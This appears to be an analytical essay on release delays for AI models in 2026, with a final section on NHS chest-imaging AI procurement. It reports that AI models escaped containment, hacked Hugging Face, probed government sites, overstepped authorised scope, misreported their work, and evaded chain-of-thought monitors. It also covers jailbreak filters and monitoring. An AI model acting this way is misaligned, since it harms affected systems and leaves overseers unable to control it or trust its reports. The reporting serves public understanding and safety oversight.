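Nearly all the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor. But Anthropic named the models it had tested, which would be risky if the comparison were false. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That outcome doesn't show whether the problem was small from the start or the government was right to insist on a repair.

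For most customers, the 19-day shutdown took away a model they had just received. Anthropic had promised subscribers two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra cost, but they got about three days before the shutdown. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait beyond 1 July, and Anthropic gave them no date. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved them on 26 June, while foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting at the end of the month.

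Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million of them would have used it every week, the shutdown prevented about 270 million user-weeks of use, three times the loss from the thousand slow hospitals in the earlier invented example. That surely overestimates what people lost, because all other Claude models stayed available and many people with access to Fable 5 would never have opened it. Still, the losses from a short interruption add up quickly when it affects every customer at once.

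Before launch, Anthropic, US and British government testers, and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The US government still issued the order, because of a report from somebody else. Early government testing may still be worthwhile, but a lab cannot count on it to prevent a later shutdown.

The order may also have lengthened buyers' reviews. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of the people using AI. A company that takes this advice adds another check before its staff can use a new model.

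### Refusals and data retention after release

Fable 5 customers did not have full access to the model. Anthropic screened each exchange with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, and sent suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, notifying the user when this happened. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would be unlikely to expose anything dangerous.

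By Anthropic's count, the classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varied widely between professions. A lawyer might never encounter them, while a biologist would encounter them constantly because Anthropic redirected most questions about biology and chemistry. For biologists, the general release on 9 June was closer to a release of the old model. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would remove those safeguards for selected biology researchers.

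On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The new filter that ended the shutdown flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging, which are among the most common uses of such a model. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said it had improved its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The less restricted version, now Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners, 147 days after Project Glasswing began.

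A new data retention rule probably delayed large organisations more than the refusals did. From 9 June, Anthropic kept all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many sessions or accounts. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But the rule overrode businesses' existing zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts and answers. Those businesses could still use Anthropic's other models under the old terms.

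Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the new terms hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a firm that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. Some firms also work under strict rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug safety reports. In these cases a developer's safety measure created work for the buyer's legal and security staff, so the delay is hard to attribute to either side alone.

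Competition may have helped change Anthropic's data retention rule. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to detect patterns of misuse without retaining business customers' data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. It planned to release the system broadly later in the autumn, and in the meantime it restored zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from businesses. Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

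A firm that could not accept retention and became eligible on 1 September waited 84 days from Fable 5's launch for usable terms. The shutdown accounted for 19 of those days, so the retention rule can have delayed such a firm by at most 65 days, slightly more than the 63 days by which Anthropic had delayed the general release. The rule would not have delayed a bank that needed until October to approve the model anyway, provided the bank could do that work while the terms were still unsettled.

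### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of partners. Bloomberg put the number at 20, according to The Stack. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit after seeing the models' capabilities and the company's plans. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after announcing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

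Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The difference was probably smaller in practice. OpenAI received the request while its main competitor's best model was offline under a government order, and it had good reason to think a refusal could lead to something worse.

The government accounts for at most 13 days of delay. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that tests cannot capture every way people might misuse a model or combine it with other tools. It continued testing during the preview and wanted to learn whether the safeguards obstructed legitimate work. It might have done some of this before general release even without a government request. But OpenAI made clear that it would have preferred broader access, and complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people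 who defend networks.

The preview also delayed less dangerous models. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and only the largest, Sol, advanced the frontier, according to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Customers who wanted the two cheaper versions for everyday work waited the same 13 days.

### Requests for a standard review process

Both interventions took place before the government had a procedure for them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, the National Security Agency would determine which models had cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special treatment. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted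 partners.

If officials test a model while the developer is still testing it, the 30 days may not delay the launch. But the 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so a limited preview like GPT-5.6's would add more time after that.

The order also stated that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to similar effect, and customers lost access to Fable 5. The order did not prevent this, because its wording leaves the government's other powers untouched.

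Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a more predictable process. OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases" under the executive order and did not want limited previews to become the long-term default. Anthropic went further. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent, based on technical facts and the same for every frontier developer. It promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, and staff to help with the tests. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. Such a scale might have shortened the June shutdown, because the two sides evidently disagreed about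 how serious Amazon's finding was.

The government finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start to use the framework. Some details emerged after officials met large technology companies on 4 August. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right demanded that the government publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favoured the big companies, because they had read the rules and most developers of open models had not.

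The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a separate, nonbinding accord, according to a Semafor report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement did not establish the process in law that Anthropic had asked for in June.

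## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

OpenAI changed its release plans twice in two months in 2026, citing the results of its own safety tests both times. In August it slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In late September it withheld the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers had to wait until 17 November for a new Astra model. OpenAI also paused some of its training twice during these months, after models did things its staff had not allowed.

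### From the Hugging Face incident to the launch of GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got out of their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls, but it held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for longer.

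Meanwhile, tests of Astra led OpenAI to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale for that reason in April, so Axios' suggestion holds only if "slowing" refers to a model's development.

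On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and said the safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it launched GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with the restricted release of Mythos, but Anthropic had kept ordinary customers waiting for nine weeks.

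OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so it is hard to tell how long the release was delayed. Astra launched 27 days after the warning of 7 August, but some of that time would have passed anyway because OpenAI was still benchmarking the model when it published the warning. The two-week training pause may already have set Astra back. If the pause and the 27 days did not overlap, and OpenAI made up none of the lost time, the delay could be as long as 41 days. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back probably did not affect the September launch.

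### What "Critical" means

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when a person gives it only a general goal.

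OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and one as Critical about seven months later. It still rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released in July after a short limited preview, as High.

The designation relied on benchmarks and on experts' judgement. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included the answers. So it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found and exploited unknown flaws.

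OpenAI tightened security on 7 August because it could not rule out the Critical level, and it made the formal designation 25 days later. If it had waited for the designation before starting on the safeguards, the launch would probably have been delayed further.

### The safeguards and their cost to users

To meet its framework's requirements for a Critical model, OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra for attacks and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, which could happen while it was still in the lab.

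OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists safeguards for the model's internal use: encryption of its saved copies, tighter access controls, and monitoring of all work in which it uses tools. The monitoring system pages staff who can stop the work. New versions also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use them widely as coding agents. Customers notice these internal requirements only as a later launch date.

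For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to follow. It also extended its internal monitoring system to customers, which took significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

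That monitoring system is the safeguard most likely to trouble ordinary businesses. OpenAI warned that it might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that a company has built with Astra, the task stops. A firm that wants an agent to work overnight would have to plan for such stops, further delaying adoption after the model goes on sale.

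Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, had also become less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests that push the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI disclosed the problem the day it released the model.

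### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed later that day that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reason, saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that staying within scope means doing only what the user has authorised, and that accurate reporting means telling the user what the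 model did, including anything it could not complete.

A model with both faults is worse than a model with either one alone. If an agent oversteps its instructions and reports it, the user can undo the damage, but if it conceals what it did, the user may not find out. The risk was greater because OpenAI had meant the new model to work with less supervision. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the main improvement was expected in tasks without human assistance.

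OpenAI's written rules do not clearly explain the decision. The Preparedness Framework does not include honesty or staying in scope among the capabilities it tracks. But in its 1 September post, OpenAI wrote that a model with Astra's cyber capabilities needs a very high standard of alignment as one of its protections. If GPT-6.1 Astra was equally capable, as seems likely, a fall in its alignment scores could have meant that its safeguards were no longer adequate. Alternatively, OpenAI's leaders may have gone beyond their rules, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

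News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. The Wall Street Journal called the release "scrapped" and Gangwar called it "canceled", whereas AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described it as a delay. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, described both a withdrawn release and likely delays. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI gave up on that version but planned to keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. For customers waiting for a better Astra, that amounts to a delay.

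### The wait for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI never released a GPT-6.1 Astra. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Individual subscribers, companies and universities all got access that day (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, its decision to withhold the model meant customers got an improved Astra 17 to 47 days late. By then, 75 days had passed since the launch of GPT-6 Astra and 50 since the decision, but both periods include time before GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

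In the meantime, these customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI also released two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026). For a few weeks, they lost only the difference between the old Astra and the new one. The interval between top models was also not unusually long. OpenAI had taken 56 days to get from the general release of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, including the slowdown in August.

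By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. But some early testers complained that the model got stuck in loops or stopped before it had finished. OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the chain-of-thought monitors in some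 tests.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work less accurately than GPT-6 Astra, but released another model with the same kind of fault seven weeks later. The second model's fault may have been much milder, and GPT-6.1 Astra had also overstepped its instructions. Still, the two decisions suggest that OpenAI was not applying a simple rule against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor. Customers can't use the September decision to predict which test results will delay the next launch.

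### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Three days before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only once it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

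Condon's headline linked the pause to the government websites, but a month later Reuters attributed it to a research model that had gained limited internet access in September (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described the company's stronger containment and its return to training.

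Anthropic had a similar summer. It disclosed around the start of September that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported. Together with the delay that Amodei announced in November, that makes four known pauses in about five months:

| Pause | Length | What stopped | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
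| OpenAI, after the July incident | 2 weeks, longer for some large runs | Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models | Incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, from 25 September | About 4 weeks at most | Training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | At least 6 weeks | Pre-training of the next model | No specific incident |

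Outsiders can rarely tell whether a training pause delayed a later release. OpenAI's autumn pause took up much of the time between the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra and the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI needed the paused training to repair the model, the pause accounts for some of the 17 to 47 days. But if GPT-6.2 Astra came from work that continued during the pause, the pause may have delayed only an unannounced model.

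### Publicity, servers and outside pressure

Publicity is a more plausible motive for the August announcement than for the one in September. A warning that an unreleased model might be extraordinarily good at hacking also advertises the model's abilities, and OpenAI later launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can). A company has a less obvious reason to announce that its new model is more deceptive than the old one. Jackson points out that OpenAI made the September announcement a day before DevDay, its conference for developers, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to news about model safety.

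The decision may have hurt OpenAI less than this suggests. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, so the company still had a new top model to sell. Withholding GPT-6 Astra itself in early September might have been much harder, because OpenAI's best product was then two months old and Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1.

A shortage of servers could also lead a company to hold back a large model. Some circumstantial evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI spent the autumn releasing cheaper models, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises that both models need less output to do the same work. But OpenAI could have limited use of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, without saying publicly that the model deceives people. OpenAI had also just paused its largest training runs, which should have freed computing capacity if the same machines could serve customers.

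OpenAI faced political pressure to slow down. B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* reports that in August more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, and that Senator Bernie Sanders urged the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. But the White House opposed slowing down. Condon reported that President Trump, asked about the dangers of AI that September, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Jackson called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra "seemingly unilateral", in contrast to the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested. OpenAI may still have wanted to avoid an order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June, particularly in the week when it had to explain its agents' behaviour to federal agencies.

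Pressure from OpenAI's staff may have mattered more. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the summer pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Wanting to keep staff is a different motive from fear of the model, but both depend on safety researchers, who are more likely to resign if their findings change nothing.

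Safety findings remain the best explanation for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. A named official described specific faults, the launch was weeks away, and the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. This evidence is stronger than that for any of the 2024 and 2025 episodes. The August slowdown is a weaker case because OpenAI had not set a public date for Astra and would have needed some of the time anyway.

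### GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale

On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, had carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The model did so at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale, and the next day it added a section to the model's system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on it.

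OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. It had built traps that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra also got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These results don't strictly contradict the institute's, because the scenarios differed and a model can improve in some situations while getting worse in others. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

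The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which could make the institute's finding less alarming, since the model may have believed that nobody would get hurt. But this would also weaken OpenAI's good results, because a model that recognises a trap has a reason to avoid it. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model was uncertain in its reasoning and attacked anyway, including targets it said were real.

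Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model failed to meet a standard set by a model that had its own problems in outside tests. Businesses had started to depend on GPT-6 Astra, so taking it off sale would have been much more drastic than withholding its successor. Labs therefore have a strong incentive to find faults before launch, and customers who want a stable supply should want them to do so.

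### Whether a private company should decide

Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision but argued that the company should not have been the one to make it, because a developer profits from selling the best model and a less scrupulous competitor can profit from its caution. Jackson also distrusted OpenAI in particular, because it had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had reportedly taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson called for a regulatory framework in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

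Several academics took a similar view in comments to the Science Media Centre. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. But Baronchelli added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

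It is doubtful that a government would have done better. OpenAI's staff had the model and its test results, and knew how they had trained it. The US government's main intervention of 2026, the order against Fable 5, contained no details and cut off far more people than it named. A regulator would presumably have made the same decision as OpenAI about GPT-6.1 Astra.

The argument for outside control is more convincing for GPT-6 Astra, because an independent tester and OpenAI reached different conclusions and only OpenAI could decide what to do next. A regulator with the power to block releases might have asked for more work on the model, which would have delayed the release further.

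### Staff doubts in November

A week after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

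The report relied on insiders' accounts, and those employees may be more worried than their colleagues. It also gives no date on which any of these models would otherwise have gone on sale, so the length of the delay can't be calculated. But the delay it describes is different in kind from those in August and September. OpenAI fixed GPT-6 Astra's safeguards within a month and replaced GPT-6.1 Astra in less than two months. If the staff who think the problem can't yet be fixed are right, the wait for the strongest models has no planned end, and faster purchasing by hospitals or banks would not shorten it.

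OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic also warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports that warning, since it began in a test environment inside OpenAI.

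## Chest-imaging AI in English hospitals

In the summer of 2023, the National Health Service (NHS) in England set out to put AI into the radiology departments of about half its hospital organisations by December. The tools were already on sale, their makers had complied with the rules for medical devices, the government was offering money to pay for them, and no lab was withholding the technology. Even so, most of the hospitals were still not using the tools in November 2024.

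The AI Diagnostic Fund gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, which together cover 66 NHS trusts. A trust is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, and an imaging network is a regional group of trusts that work together on scans. England has 124 acute trusts, the kind that run general hospitals. Nearly all the networks wanted AI for chest X-rays, mainly to spot signs of lung cancer and to move urgent cases up the queue. The tools only support decisions. Staff are supposed to read each image themselves before they look at the AI's report, and their reading takes precedence.

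The best account of the programme is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from University College London. The team studied 10 of the 12 networks between March and September 2024, and looked more closely at two trusts in each of three networks. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents.

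The study probably makes the programme look a little smoother than it was. One of the two missing networks stayed out of the study because it was having too much trouble with the project. The researchers also spoke mostly to people running the project, and they warn that they may have missed colleagues with a lower opinion of it. Every trust in the study had outside funding, so a hospital that has to find the money itself might take longer or never start.

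### Planned and actual dates

NHS England, which ran the programme, expected the networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and the first hospitals to use the tools a month later. These are the dates for the three networks that the researchers studied in depth:

| | Contract signed | Months late | Tool in clinical use | Months from contract to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | November 2023 | – | From December 2023 | 1 |
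| Network A | March 2024 | 4 | September to December 2024 | 6 to 9 |
| Network B | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 4 |
| Network C | May 2024 | 6 | July to December 2024 | 2 to 7 |

The first trusts in the programme went live in April or May 2024. By November, 24 of the 66 were using the tools, and by June 2025, 43 were, which left 23 without them a year and a half after the planned start. The newest count is 64 in July 2026, given by Rob Dale, who leads the programme at NHS England, in *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consulting firm KPMG in Civil Service World. If all 64 belong to the original 66, two trusts were still without the tools.

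The official plan is a poor baseline for measuring delay because it allowed one month between contract and use, and even the fastest trust in these three networks needed about two. The fund's launch in July 2023 is a better starting point, and counting from it gives 12 to 18 months for the three networks. That still somewhat understates the adoption delay. Some trusts had relationships with AI suppliers before the fund existed, so at least some of these products had been available for longer.

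A late contract did not always delay the start of use by as much. Network B signed six months after Network A but went live only a month after the last of Network A's trusts. It may have used the wait to prepare, or its hospitals may have been easier to connect. Either way, contracting delayed Network B's use of the AI by less than the ten months by which it missed its target date for signing.

### From specification to contract

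Each network began by forming a panel to write a specification, a document setting out for suppliers what the tool must do. The panel needed radiologists, radiographers (who take the images), and people who understood the hospitals' IT and data rules. Newer networks had more trouble finding these people than well-established ones, which already knew whom to ask. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to write the specification. NHS England helped by circulating a template. This step is mostly administration, although a specification that names the wrong patients or findings could cause safety problems later.

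The panels then judged between four and nine bids each, 6.6 on average, so the ten networks assessed about 66 bids from 16 suppliers. This was the closest the buying process came to checking whether the tool was any good. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the team's fuller report, says that quality generally carried the most weight, at 40% to 80% of the score, and that in most networks the winner ranked first on quality. But the panels had little evidence beyond the documents. Some networks asked suppliers for presentations, while others decided on the documents alone. Panel members complained that there was too much technical documentation and that integration plans did not match the IT systems described in the specification.

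The ten separate competitions seem to have achieved little. Nine of the ten networks had chosen a supplier by the end of the research, and all nine had picked one of the same two companies. A single national competition would have spared radiologists from reading so many bids. But it would also have given hospitals less say, and some clinicians already resented losing a supplier they knew when their network chose another.

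Contracting was almost entirely administrative work. Every network heard from losing suppliers, some of whom wanted feedback for their next bid, while others alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Several networks had never dealt with this before. The right to challenge a public contract protects taxpayers from favouritism, but it doesn't make software that reads X-rays safer.

The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their members. In some networks, one trust signed and the others agreed to adopt its contract, while elsewhere each trust did its own contracting. Ramsay and colleagues estimate that these arrangements delayed preparations by several weeks. This is one of the few individual causes for which they estimate the length of the delay.

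### Approvals, IT systems and staff time

Once a contract was in place, individual trusts did most of the work. Each had to approve the tool's handling of patient data and its clinical safety. The clinical approval involved a hazard log, which lists the ways the tool could harm a patient and what the hospital will do about each. Both approvals are safety checks, but the data review protects patients' privacy and has little to do with whether the AI reads an X-ray correctly.

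Much of the delay came from how the trusts organised the checks. They had their own forms and committees, and many could not or would not process documents in another trust's format, so staff had to rework the same product's paperwork from one trust to the next. Some committees met so rarely that finished documents had to wait for the next meeting. In one trust, the clinical safety officer instead went through the hazard documents in an extended project meeting. This was the same check, but approval came sooner, so at least part of the wait elsewhere was avoidable.

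The hazard reviews could also find problems that a regulator would probably miss. One site could not control access to the diagnostic system for each person, so it asked how it would stop untrained staff from using the AI. It decided to keep a training log, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often.

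Such differences are one reason to introduce a tool in stages. The Royal Surrey trust started with patients referred by family doctors in September 2024 and added its emergency department on 11 March 2025 (Phillips, *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*). A survey would have counted the hospital as an adopter from September, six months before the tool was used for emergency patients.

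Hospital IT also caused delays. A radiology department typically has one system that stores images and another that manages bookings and reports. Trusts in the same network often had different versions from different vendors, so engineers had to connect the AI separately at each trust. Some of the AI companies had never connected a product to NHS systems. One network had already moved its trusts to common systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to make the same move, which delayed this deployment but may help with the next AI tool.

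Connecting the systems is ordinary engineering, but it also involves safety tests. Hospitals ran old scans through the tool to check that it worked as expected. Some then used a "shadow mode", in which the AI processes current scans but nobody acts on its results. A trust that skipped this might have gone live some weeks earlier, but would have discovered any faults only after the tool was in use for patients' care. The 2025 paper describes no trust that abandoned its tool after these tests, so it is unclear how often they revealed serious faults.

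Staff shortages slowed nearly every step. NHS leaders wanted AI partly because radiology departments had too few people for their workload, but those same people had to judge bids, fill in hazard logs and attend training, some of it during the busy winter months. In most networks, suppliers trained a few "super users" who then taught their colleagues. The training is a safety measure because it teaches staff to make up their own minds before they see the AI's output, but waiting weeks for a radiologist to have a free hour serves no safety purpose.

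The fund also withheld money until a trust had supplied data on how its chest diagnostics performed before AI. Seven networks struggled to do so quickly because the figures were in separate systems that nobody had linked. A hospital needs this data to tell later whether a tool has helped, but the data does not show whether the tool is safe to switch on.

Clinicians' doubts seem to have mattered least. Some senior doctors worried about AI making decisions without them and about who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis, a concern close to the fear of being sued. The training did not resolve these concerns. But the researchers do not attribute any missed date to opposition from doctors, and in the second phase of their study they were surprised by how much staff liked the tools.

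Nobody has published a breakdown of the 12 to 18 months by cause, so any ranking is partly guesswork. The work before the contract was largely administrative, apart from the panels' judgement of quality. After the contract was signed, the time was spent on safety checks and on repeating them in dozens of places. If every trust had accepted one shared set of documents, most of the safety benefit would probably have remained, because the product was the same and only the checks that depend on local systems and staff needed repeating.

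### What shortened the process

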